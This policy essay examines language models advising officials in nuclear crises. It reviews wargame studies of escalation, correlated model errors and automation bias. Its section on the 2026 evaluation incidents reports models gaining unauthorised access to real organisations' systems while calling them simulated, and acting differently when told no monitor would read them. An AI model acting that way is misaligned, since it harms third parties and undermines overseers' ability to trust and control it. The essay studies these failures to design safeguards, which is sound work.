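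The later studies are larger or follow a crisis for longer.

| Study | Models and runs | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues (2025) | 7 models; 66,473 questions from 400 scenarios | Choices on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances | With two options, three models told the US and Britain to use force over half the time; none did so for China, India or Russia |
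| Payne | 3 models; 21 games, 329 turns | How far each model escalated and how well it predicted its opponent | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | 8 models; 380,560 answers to 9,514 prompts | Choices on escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons | Nuclear threats or strikes in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model |
| Chupilkin | 20 models; 12,800 ratings | Willingness to start a war | All 20 models became less willing when told of the test |

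Payne's simulation shows most clearly how a model can misjudge intentions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The escalation scale ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450.

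GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate far more in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation score was 900 in those games and 175, about the level of nuclear posturing, in games without one. Its opponents did not foresee this. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead at turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude's inference was reasonable given the record, and an official might well have found it convincing.

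The simulation also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player learned that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, while Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but models that could see the results of earlier turns may simply have been playing to win. Under the rules, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. Touchent's experiment has a similar limit, since launching eliminates an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and ends the game. Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game because several models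 had refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike.

Payne had found almost the opposite about six months earlier. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models escalated only once in more than 700 decisions across three scenarios written in the language of diplomacy. The two results come from different models and very different tasks. Together they suggest that a model's rate of escalation in one set-up may not carry over to another.

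### What they say about advice to real officials

The simulations are good evidence that models' answers can change for reasons that should not matter, such as the question being repeated. They also let researchers compare models under the same conditions. An official could reasonably conclude from them that one answer from one model is not enough to act on.

Tests of language models in simulated crises can't show how often a model would give bad advice in a real one. A false alarm has a clear definition, but the two benchmarks led by Jensen have no correct answers to score against, and the 2026 benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. One model chose nuclear options 23% of the time, but that is not necessarily its error rate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that escalation is sometimes desirable.

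Differences between countries are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the 2026 benchmark, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect prejudice in the training data or real differences in nuclear doctrine. The models took some account of doctrine, since a quarter of the China answers that the researchers examined closely mentioned the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

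A fixed list of options also leaves out much of what a good adviser would suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues (2026) added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 of those arms control answers, the models proposed cooperation with conditions.

In Payne's games, the models also acted as leaders rather than advisers, and their choices took effect without anyone reading them first. A real official could question or ignore a model's advice, but might also accept it too readily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* therefore recommends putting human decision-makers into the simulations at critical moments. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that models behave like human decision-makers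 or states.

The results of even a realistic simulation would apply only to the system tested. A government's model would have its own instructions and access to classified documents, and either could change its answers. Chupilkin's result also raises the possibility that a model looks safer when it is obviously being tested than it is in use.

### What the two kinds of error have in common

With both false alarms and model errors, people receive false information in a format they have learned to trust. The simulated attack of November 1979 appeared on the same screens as real warnings, and the false counts of June 1980 arrived in the format of real attack messages. A language model's mistake could reach an official in an ordinary intelligence briefing. A model can also pass on false information without malfunctioning, by accurately summarizing a false report.

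Time is also short in both cases. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the US military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in the Iran campaign, and that it might need less than four hours to prepare the next strike. That is much longer than a missile warning allows, but at that volume people have little time to check each piece of analysis. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that time pressure may also affect a model's answers. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change.

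The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. In the earlier example of a crisis, officers put the odds of an attack at about 1 to 1,000 before any alarm, and one sensor alarm raised the probability to about 50%. If a model first wrongly persuades them that the adversary is preparing to strike, and their starting odds rise to 1 to 100, the same false alarm raises the probability to about 91%, as high as two independent alarms raised it in calm times.

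## Data separation, output checks and action limits applied to language models

After its false warnings, NORAD moved software tests to a separate building and added error-detecting codes to its messages. The Joint Chiefs told commands not to move forces on unconfirmed data. A government could adapt all three safeguards to a language model that advises officials, but the model's inputs and outputs are text, which is harder to separate and check than a missile count.

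### How exercise text could reach a live assessment

A wargame produces intelligence reports, orders and diplomatic messages about an invented crisis, and the people who write them try to make them look real. If a model drew on these documents during a real crisis, its summary might list an invented mobilisation beside a real one.

This could happen through a shared document store. Before answering, many systems search a collection of documents and copy the most relevant passages into the model's prompt. The search program usually cuts each document into short passages and ranks them by how well they match the question. An exercise report about a mobilisation closely matches a question about a mobilisation. If the program cuts that report into 80 passages and the word EXERCISE appears only at the top and bottom of the report, 78 of the passages carry no warning.

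Exercise text could also stay in the conversation history. The prompt usually includes everything the user and the model have written in that session, and some systems carry notes from one session to the next. An officer who rehearses a crisis in the morning and asks about a real one in the afternoon may get an answer that mixes the two. Systems also condense long conversations, and the condensed version may leave out that the morning's crisis was invented.

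Exercise material is hardest to separate out when it enters a model through training data. Training on wargame reports changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Nobody can then find and delete the passage responsible, and the model's answer won't cite an exercise document that someone could recognise.

A separate installation is a second copy of the system for exercises, with its own computers, documents and user accounts, and it blocks only some of these routes.

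| Route | Does a separate installation close it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Yes, if nobody copies files across | An exercise label on every passage, which the search program can filter out |
| Conversation history | Yes, if saved notes are separate too | A new session for each real event |
| Training data | No, if both copies run the same trained model | A record of which exercise material the developers used |

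Classified networks separate documents by how secret they are, so they don't keep exercise reports apart from equally secret reports of real events. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon reached agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on such networks.

US policy also favours sharing data. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that requires officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. One project aims to speed up "sim-ops feedback loops", which presumably means using simulation results in operations and operational data in simulations. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to set up exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several secure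 networks. Sharing helps analysts, who give worse advice when they can't find a relevant report, but it also makes labels on individual passages more important.

Data separation should work well for documents and conversations, provided that engineers enforce it in the system instead of relying on users to remember it. The system should also log which passages went into each answer, so that staff can trace any that should not have been used. Separation works badly for training data. Excluding all exercise material would prevent contamination, but there have been so few nuclear crises that developers might have little else to train on.

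### When a model takes a real crisis for a test

A model could also mistake a real nuclear crisis for a test, and the rarity of real crises makes this error more likely. Suppose that models receive 100,000 invented nuclear crises for every real one, and that the details in one prompt are 100 times as likely to appear in a real crisis as in an invented one. Those details would raise the odds that the crisis is real from 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. A model that weighed this evidence correctly would still conclude that it was almost certainly being tested.

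Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and coding work came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

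The models were much worse at recognising real use as real. In a separate comparison of real coding sessions, they answered "test" between 41% and 60% of the time on average, depending on which model had done the coding. These figures probably overstate the problem, because asking models about tests encourages them to suspect one. The experiment also doesn't show whether models consider the possibility of a test unprompted or act on it.

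Measurements of the models' internal activity agree with this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only that activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

There is also some evidence that awareness of being tested changes what models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the figures that Anthropic published for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its test transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The models really were being tested, so 43% is not the rate at which they would mistake a real crisis for a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed the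 model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic accepts that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Models have already acted on real systems while describing them as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. After finding more transcripts in August, the company identified a fourth incident, from January. By contrast, in a case that the UK AI Security Institute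 reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure in which the models had believed what they were told. In September, it withdrew part of this explanation after studying the records more closely. It had shown fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence from that model's incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions and had described it as part of the simulation in 72%.

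The earlier conversation seems to have biased how the model interpreted new evidence. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers, but the share later fell to almost zero.

These models were carrying out simulated cyberattacks, so their mistakes are only indirect evidence about models that advise officials. But an official could easily create the same conditions by beginning a session with "this is an exercise" and continuing it when a real crisis starts. The incidents suggest that the model might keep treating the crisis as invented even as evidence accumulated that it was real.

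When Anthropic reran the incident with a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A live system should therefore state in every prompt that the situation is real.

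This remedy may stop working, because anyone can write "this is real" in a test, and models may learn to ignore the phrase if testers use it often. A longer-lasting solution is a model that gives the same advice whether a scenario looks real or like a test. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, encourage the model to behave as if the consequences may be real. A government could check for consistent advice by giving a model the same scenario with and without signs of a test, much as Chupilkin did, and reject a model whose advice changes substantially.

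Separate installations don't protect against this error, and obvious exercise labels may make it harder to detect. If the model can read the label, its answers in the exercise are weak evidence of how it would answer in a real crisis. It would be better to put the label where officers and the search program can read it but the model can't.

### What a check on the text can prove

An error-detecting code can show that the text on an official's screen is the text the model produced, but not that it is true. Codes are more useful for confirming that nobody has altered a source document since an analyst filed it, or that the installed model is exactly the version the testers approved.

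Each kind of statement needs a different check for truth. Quotations are the easiest to check. The system can require the model to name a source for each quotation, and an ordinary program can then search that source for the exact words. This catches invented quotations, but a real one can still mislead. If a report reads "we do not believe that the brigade has left its base", a model could quote "the brigade has left its base" and pass the check. The display should show the full passage around each quotation, with any statement of confidence attached to it.

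A program can also check a model's figures against a database. If the model writes that an adversary has 12 submarines at sea, the program can look up the current count. Both figures must use the same date, area and definition, because a count that was 12 yesterday may be nine today. The program should be separate from the model, which might also misread the database if it checked its own figure.

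Staff can't check a model's judgment of an adversary's intentions against a database, but they can test whether it depends on how they asked. They could describe a mobilisation as "this bluff" in one version of the question and "these preparations for war" in another, reverse the order of the evidence, and change details that shouldn't matter. Such effects can be large. In Anthropic's investigation, the share of Claude Mythos 5's answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic told the model that nobody monitoring the test would read the answer.

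A stable answer may still be wrong. Suppose that a correct judgment stays the same through ten rewordings 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If the judgment has an even chance of being correct, passing the test raises that chance to 67%, while failing lowers it to 25%. Passing only doubles the odds that the judgment is correct, so it is far weaker evidence than a good sensor's alarm. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting advice than for confirming it.

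Anthropic's experiment with separate pieces of evidence suggests another check for long crises. Staff could periodically give the recent evidence to a fresh session, without the earlier conversation, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. They should also leave out the first session's reasoning, because one of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident after reading the model's reasoning and treating the environment as simulated.

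Quotation and figure checks are easy and reliable enough to require for every factual summary, provided that the official can see the sources. Neither check detects important facts that the model left out. Stability checks are worth running on judgments about intentions, but officials should treat a pass as weak evidence.

### Testing each new version before use

All these checks may work differently when a company changes its model, because results for one version are a poor guide to the next. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models may have improved, or they may have recognised the simulation, since they acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

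Offline testing means running a new version on a separate system, where nobody relies on its answers, before it replaces the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes testing a new model by having it continue records of real work, while another model imitates the responses of the software tools it uses. A military version of this test could reuse questions that staff asked during earlier, less serious crises. These would look more like real use than questions written for a test, though they would not include a nuclear alert.

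Such tests need many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version makes errors in 2% of summaries instead of 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly this many summaries from each version:

```
n = 7.84 x (0.01 x 0.99 + 0.02 x 0.98) / (0.02 - 0.01)^2
  = about 2,300
```

There may be little time for checks, because the Department of War's strategy calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Checking 2,300 summaries in that time means about 80 a day, which is feasible for a team with good software. But the strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Its stated reason is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of drafting routine reports, where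 a better model helps every day and someone can correct a mistake. It is much less convincing for nuclear crises, where using an older model for a few more months would probably do little harm.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum issued in June, provides a better basis for offline testing. It requires agencies to test AI systems and to ensure that no company can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Without the second requirement, a company could replace a model after testers had approved it.

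Testing each version is necessary, but testers find only the failures they think to look for. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Tests for military advice should therefore include cases where an exercise report is in a live document store and where a real event begins during an exercise.

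### No force movements on model output alone

The language-model equivalent of the Joint Chiefs' June 1980 rule would bar anyone from raising readiness or moving forces on a model's output alone. An order to do either would have to cite evidence that did not come from a model, and the model would be technically unable to send orders itself.

Telling the model to hold back would not be enough. When Anthropic reran one point in the Mythos 5 incident with added evidence that the target was real, the share of replies noting this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. The technical limit also matters because one Department of War project is developing AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which extends to striking a target.

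The rule should let officers act on a model's warning in ways that do almost no harm if the warning is wrong. Waking an analyst or asking a radar crew to check its data takes little effort, and an adversary won't notice. The rule would also cause little delay in a missile attack, because officers would get warnings directly from the satellites and radars.

The main objection is that advice can shape a decision without triggering any action. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that AI is becoming part of how the military acquires, filters and acts on knowledge. A rule about the final order doesn't control the filtering. Suppose a model's output describes a mobilisation as preparation for war, and satellite pictures confirm that tanks have moved. An official who then raises the alert level has followed the rule, because the order cites real pictures. But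 the pictures would look the same if the mobilisation were a bluff, so the decision still depends on the model's interpretation.

Bad advice to wait is even harder to stop. If a model calls real preparations for war a bluff and the official therefore does nothing, the rule has no order to block. A model can also leave the best option off a list, and the official may never think of it.

A stricter rule could solve part of this problem by requiring evidence from outside the model to support the particular claim on which the order depends. The written reasons for the order would also have to make sense with the model's text removed. In the example, the official would need another reason to think that the tanks were preparing to attack. Officials could still invent such reasons afterwards, particularly under pressure.

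The objection is correct that an action limit doesn't make a model's advice safe, but the limit is still worth having. It is cheap, works even when no one knows why the model was wrong, and keeps forces from moving on a model's mistake before anyone has looked at other evidence. It should apply to every model that advises on military action, with the stricter version for any step an adversary could see or officers could not reverse. NSPM-11 also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, but a rule about weapons may not cover a model that only writes advice, so the limit probably needs a separate order.

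## Independent confirmation and human judgment applied to language models

An official who doubts one language model's answer can easily ask another, since the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Agreement between two models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes, though it may look as convincing as a satellite and a radar both reporting a missile.

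### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. The models' answers came from two public leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
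| Pairs choosing the same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly described a link between them.

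Comparison with random picking is a lenient standard. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But a shared mistake does the same damage to an official whatever its cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether better models are more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the comparison needs a correction:

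```
similarity = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance)
             --------------------------------------------------
                   (1 - agreement expected by chance)
```

A score of 0 means two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Scores rose with accuracy on both tests in the study, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

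Both papers date from 2025 and rely on multiple-choice questions, so their figures may not hold for newer models that write intelligence assessments. Chupilkin's 2026 experiment is closer to the subject. All 20 models in it became less willing to start a war when told of a test. The experiment didn't measure errors, but it shows that models from different companies reacted in the same way to a sentence that should not have mattered.

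### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a brigade has left its base, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The table compares a case in which their errors are independent with one in which the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
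| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | about 6% | about 14% |
| Share of the first model's mistakes that the second exposes | 80% | 40% |
| Similarity score | 0 | 0.5 |

The 60% here is an assumption and differs from the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured, which is the chance that two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, that chance is always 100% because there is only one wrong option.

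The odds that one model's answer is right are 4 to 1. Agreement from an independent second model raises them to 16 to 1, but agreement from the model that shares the first one's errors raises them only to 6 to 1. The shared errors limit the increase to a factor of 1.5, no more than the field hospitals near the border raised the odds in the earlier example of a possible bluff.

Disagreement changes the odds more than agreement does, cutting them to even in both columns, because when the models differ each is equally likely to be right. A second model is therefore more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. Someone should read the original reports when the two disagree, but officials should hardly raise their confidence if they agree.

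Two models should answer separately, and a person should compare the results. Showing the second model the first one's answer and asking whether it is correct would be worse, because a judging model passes a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

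Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If every employer had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models' rankings were clearly not independent.

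### What would count as independent evidence

Two models can make the same mistake simply because they were given the same reports. If an informant invents a mobilisation, both models can summarise his report accurately and both summaries will be false. The models were probably also trained on much of the same public writing about past crises, so they may interpret an ambiguous move in the same way. An official who pastes the same question into both also gives both the assumptions it contains.

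Buying the second model from another company does not completely remove any of these causes. Giving the models different material helps more. If one read only intercepted messages and the other only analysts' notes on satellite pictures, a false message could not mislead both. The models might still tend to interpret evidence in the same way, and a bluffing government can stage both kinds of evidence.

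Better confirmation comes from outside the models, for example from a new satellite picture, a source with separate access, or an analyst who read the original reports and reached a view before seeing any model's text. It also has to bear on the claim being checked, so a picture of moving tanks adds little if the claim is about intentions.

If an analyst at another agency drafts a report with the same model, the report looks like a second, independent source but may repeat the first one's mistake. Each report should therefore state whether the analyst used a model to write it and which documents the model drew on.

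### Would people catch bad advice?

Human judgment is the other possible check, and it can fail in two ways. People may accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence (automation bias), or they may reject its advice even when they have good reason to trust it (algorithm aversion).

Relying on automated systems and rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two accidents in 2003, which killed three people, to faults in the tracking and identification systems of the US Patriot air-defence missile and a practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had correctly identified as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew rejected the system's output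 under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn measured automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

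People changed 23% of their answers after getting advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. These rates combine good and bad advice, so they don't measure how often the AI's advice misled people.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. The paper's headline figures are lower, 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they are percentages of all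 rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem if true. The number of trials suggests that this percentage is too high. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four-ninths of those came with AI advice, there would be about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and did not change would count as having rejected correct advice.

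Training may explain the cadets' advantage over the civilians, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the two surveys were three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Experienced soldiers may instead trust AI advice too little. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were reluctant to follow the system, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and less reluctant when it explained its recommendations. This is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a machine suggests, but reluctance protects against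 bad advice only if it is stronger when the advice is bad.

A person can also distrust machines in general and still fail to check a particular machine's output. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Yet they made less effort when the AI was confident.

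These results are probably too optimistic for advice about an adversary's intentions. The aircraft recommendation was a single word, friend or enemy, and participants could compare it with a picture. A language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer and reply to objections, and its users have no similar picture of an adversary's intentions to check the answer against. They may also have come to expect the model to be right. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

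### Could an officer overrule an AI's assessment?

In June 1980 officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, yet the false missile counts still sent bomber crews to their aircraft and set off conferences. One argument drawn from those alerts is that an AI assessment would be even harder to overrule, because it would look coherent, unlike the faulty counts, and officers would know that the program had taken in more reports than they could read.

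A telephone call would also help less if the officers at the other end were reading the same assessment and could not explain it. On this view, having a person in the loop guarantees little, because that person follows procedures that assume the display is probably right.

Officers can question a language model, whereas nobody could ask NORAD's multiplexer why it had reported 2,020 missiles. An officer can ask a model which reports mention a mobilisation, then open them to check that they do. The officer can also ask what evidence would count against the model's conclusion, and then look for it.

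This reply works well for claims that an officer can trace to a document, but it is much weaker for judgments, because a model's explanation can be incomplete and its answer can shift towards the user's beliefs. If a model withdraws its assessment after an officer objects, the withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the officer was right.

Explanations can make matters worse by raising acceptance of a model's output without raising accuracy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias which found that the best designs get people to verify the output, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Questioning a model is therefore useful mainly when it leads the officer to check evidence outside the model. Missile warning systems should therefore keep their direct sensor displays, because an officer can read one in seconds but may need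 half an hour to read a dozen reports.

### What conferences, confidence ratings and training would need

The warning conferences of 1980 brought together duty officers from four command posts with partly different data. If all four had read the same model's summary, the conference would have added little, because they would mostly have repeated it. At least one participant should work from the original reports without seeing the model's text, and speak first. The others should state their own views before seeing the model's assessment. The person working without the model may miss a report that it found. The procedure also takes time, so it suits a crisis that lasts days better than a missile warning.

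At the lowest level of conference, officers also need a way to set aside information they don't trust, something they lacked on 3 June 1980. A duty officer should be able to record that an assessment is unexplained, tell the other posts to disregard it, and continue working from other evidence.

Confidence ratings need more change than conferences. The phrase "high confidence" was already ambiguous at NORAD. With a language model, it could mean that the sources are reliable, that the summary matches them, or just that the model wrote the words "high confidence". A rating should state separately:

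- how reliable the original reports are, according to the people who collected them;
- how often this version of the model makes errors in summaries, according to tests;
- how likely the conclusion is, according to a named officer.

For an adversary's intentions, the second item would usually have to read "unknown", because nobody has a measured error rate to report.

The wording matters because people act on it. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they heard that testing was still going on. Both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random, so the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often because of a description that had no bearing on accuracy. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were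 accurate. If people also check less when an AI sounds sure, as Agarwal and colleagues found, a model should not be allowed to rate its confidence in its own judgments.

Agarwal and colleagues propose instead that the AI decide the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones. That may be efficient for fact-checking, where someone can later count the mistakes, but it would be reckless for nuclear warnings, where one confident mistake could be irreversible.

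*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists training among its remedies, along with changes to design and procedure. The training would have to go beyond an introduction to the software. In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI followed the machine most, so a short course might lead beginners to rely on it too much. This is only a warning, because the experiment compared different people and did not track anyone through a course.

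Crews need practice with the errors that language models make, such as leaving a source's doubts out of a summary or including an exercise report among real ones. As in simulations of missile attacks, instructors should mix these errors with sound advice and count how often crews accept the errors and how often they reject the sound advice. A general who has never seen the model fail may overrule a captain who has, so the senior officials who receive the advice need the same practice as the duty officers.

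Standing orders also have to fit the training. If an order tells staff to follow the model unless they can prove it wrong, even well-trained officers will pass on its errors.

### What "human control" of nuclear weapons covers

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the point.

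The sentence has some value, because each government can quote it if the other seems to be automating a launch decision. But it affirms the need for human control without requiring either government to maintain it, and it doesn't define human control or provide a way to check it.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act the U.S. Congress passed for 2025, makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons, and the checks that confirm whether an order comes from someone with authority to give it. The section also supports using AI in early-warning networks and in planning, provided that the government takes particular care.

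Congress therefore safeguarded what happens after the president decides, but the risk from bad advice arises before that. Suppose a president reads a model's summary that wrongly describes an adversary as preparing to strike, chooses the first of three options the model has ranked, and orders an attack. A human has made the decision and other humans carry it out, which apparently satisfies both the Lima statement and the statute. Neither requires that the president see the original reports, that an analyst endorse the assessment, or that anyone tell the president a model wrote it.

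A separate international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses the problem more directly. According to the text Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train users to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration leaves the content of that training to each country.

Several proposals in Congress would go further than the 2025 act, though mostly on launch decisions. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three Senate bills from 2026:

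| Sponsor | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | Ban the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Restrict AI in nuclear weapons deployment; require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI |
| Adam Schiff | Write into law the Pentagon's policy against removing humans from nuclear decisions; require records of how commanders chose targets when they used AI-enabled weapons |

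A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill-summary site PolicyRisk reports that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would ban using AI to decide a nuclear launch.

A ban on AI deciding or authorising a launch would still allow the president in the Lima example to follow the model's ranking. Gillibrand's bill might cover that case, depending on whether an order based on a model's advice counts as an action involving AI. Schiff's requirement for records would be useful if Congress extended it from weapons to advice, because investigators could then examine the official's question, the model's answer and the reports it drew on.
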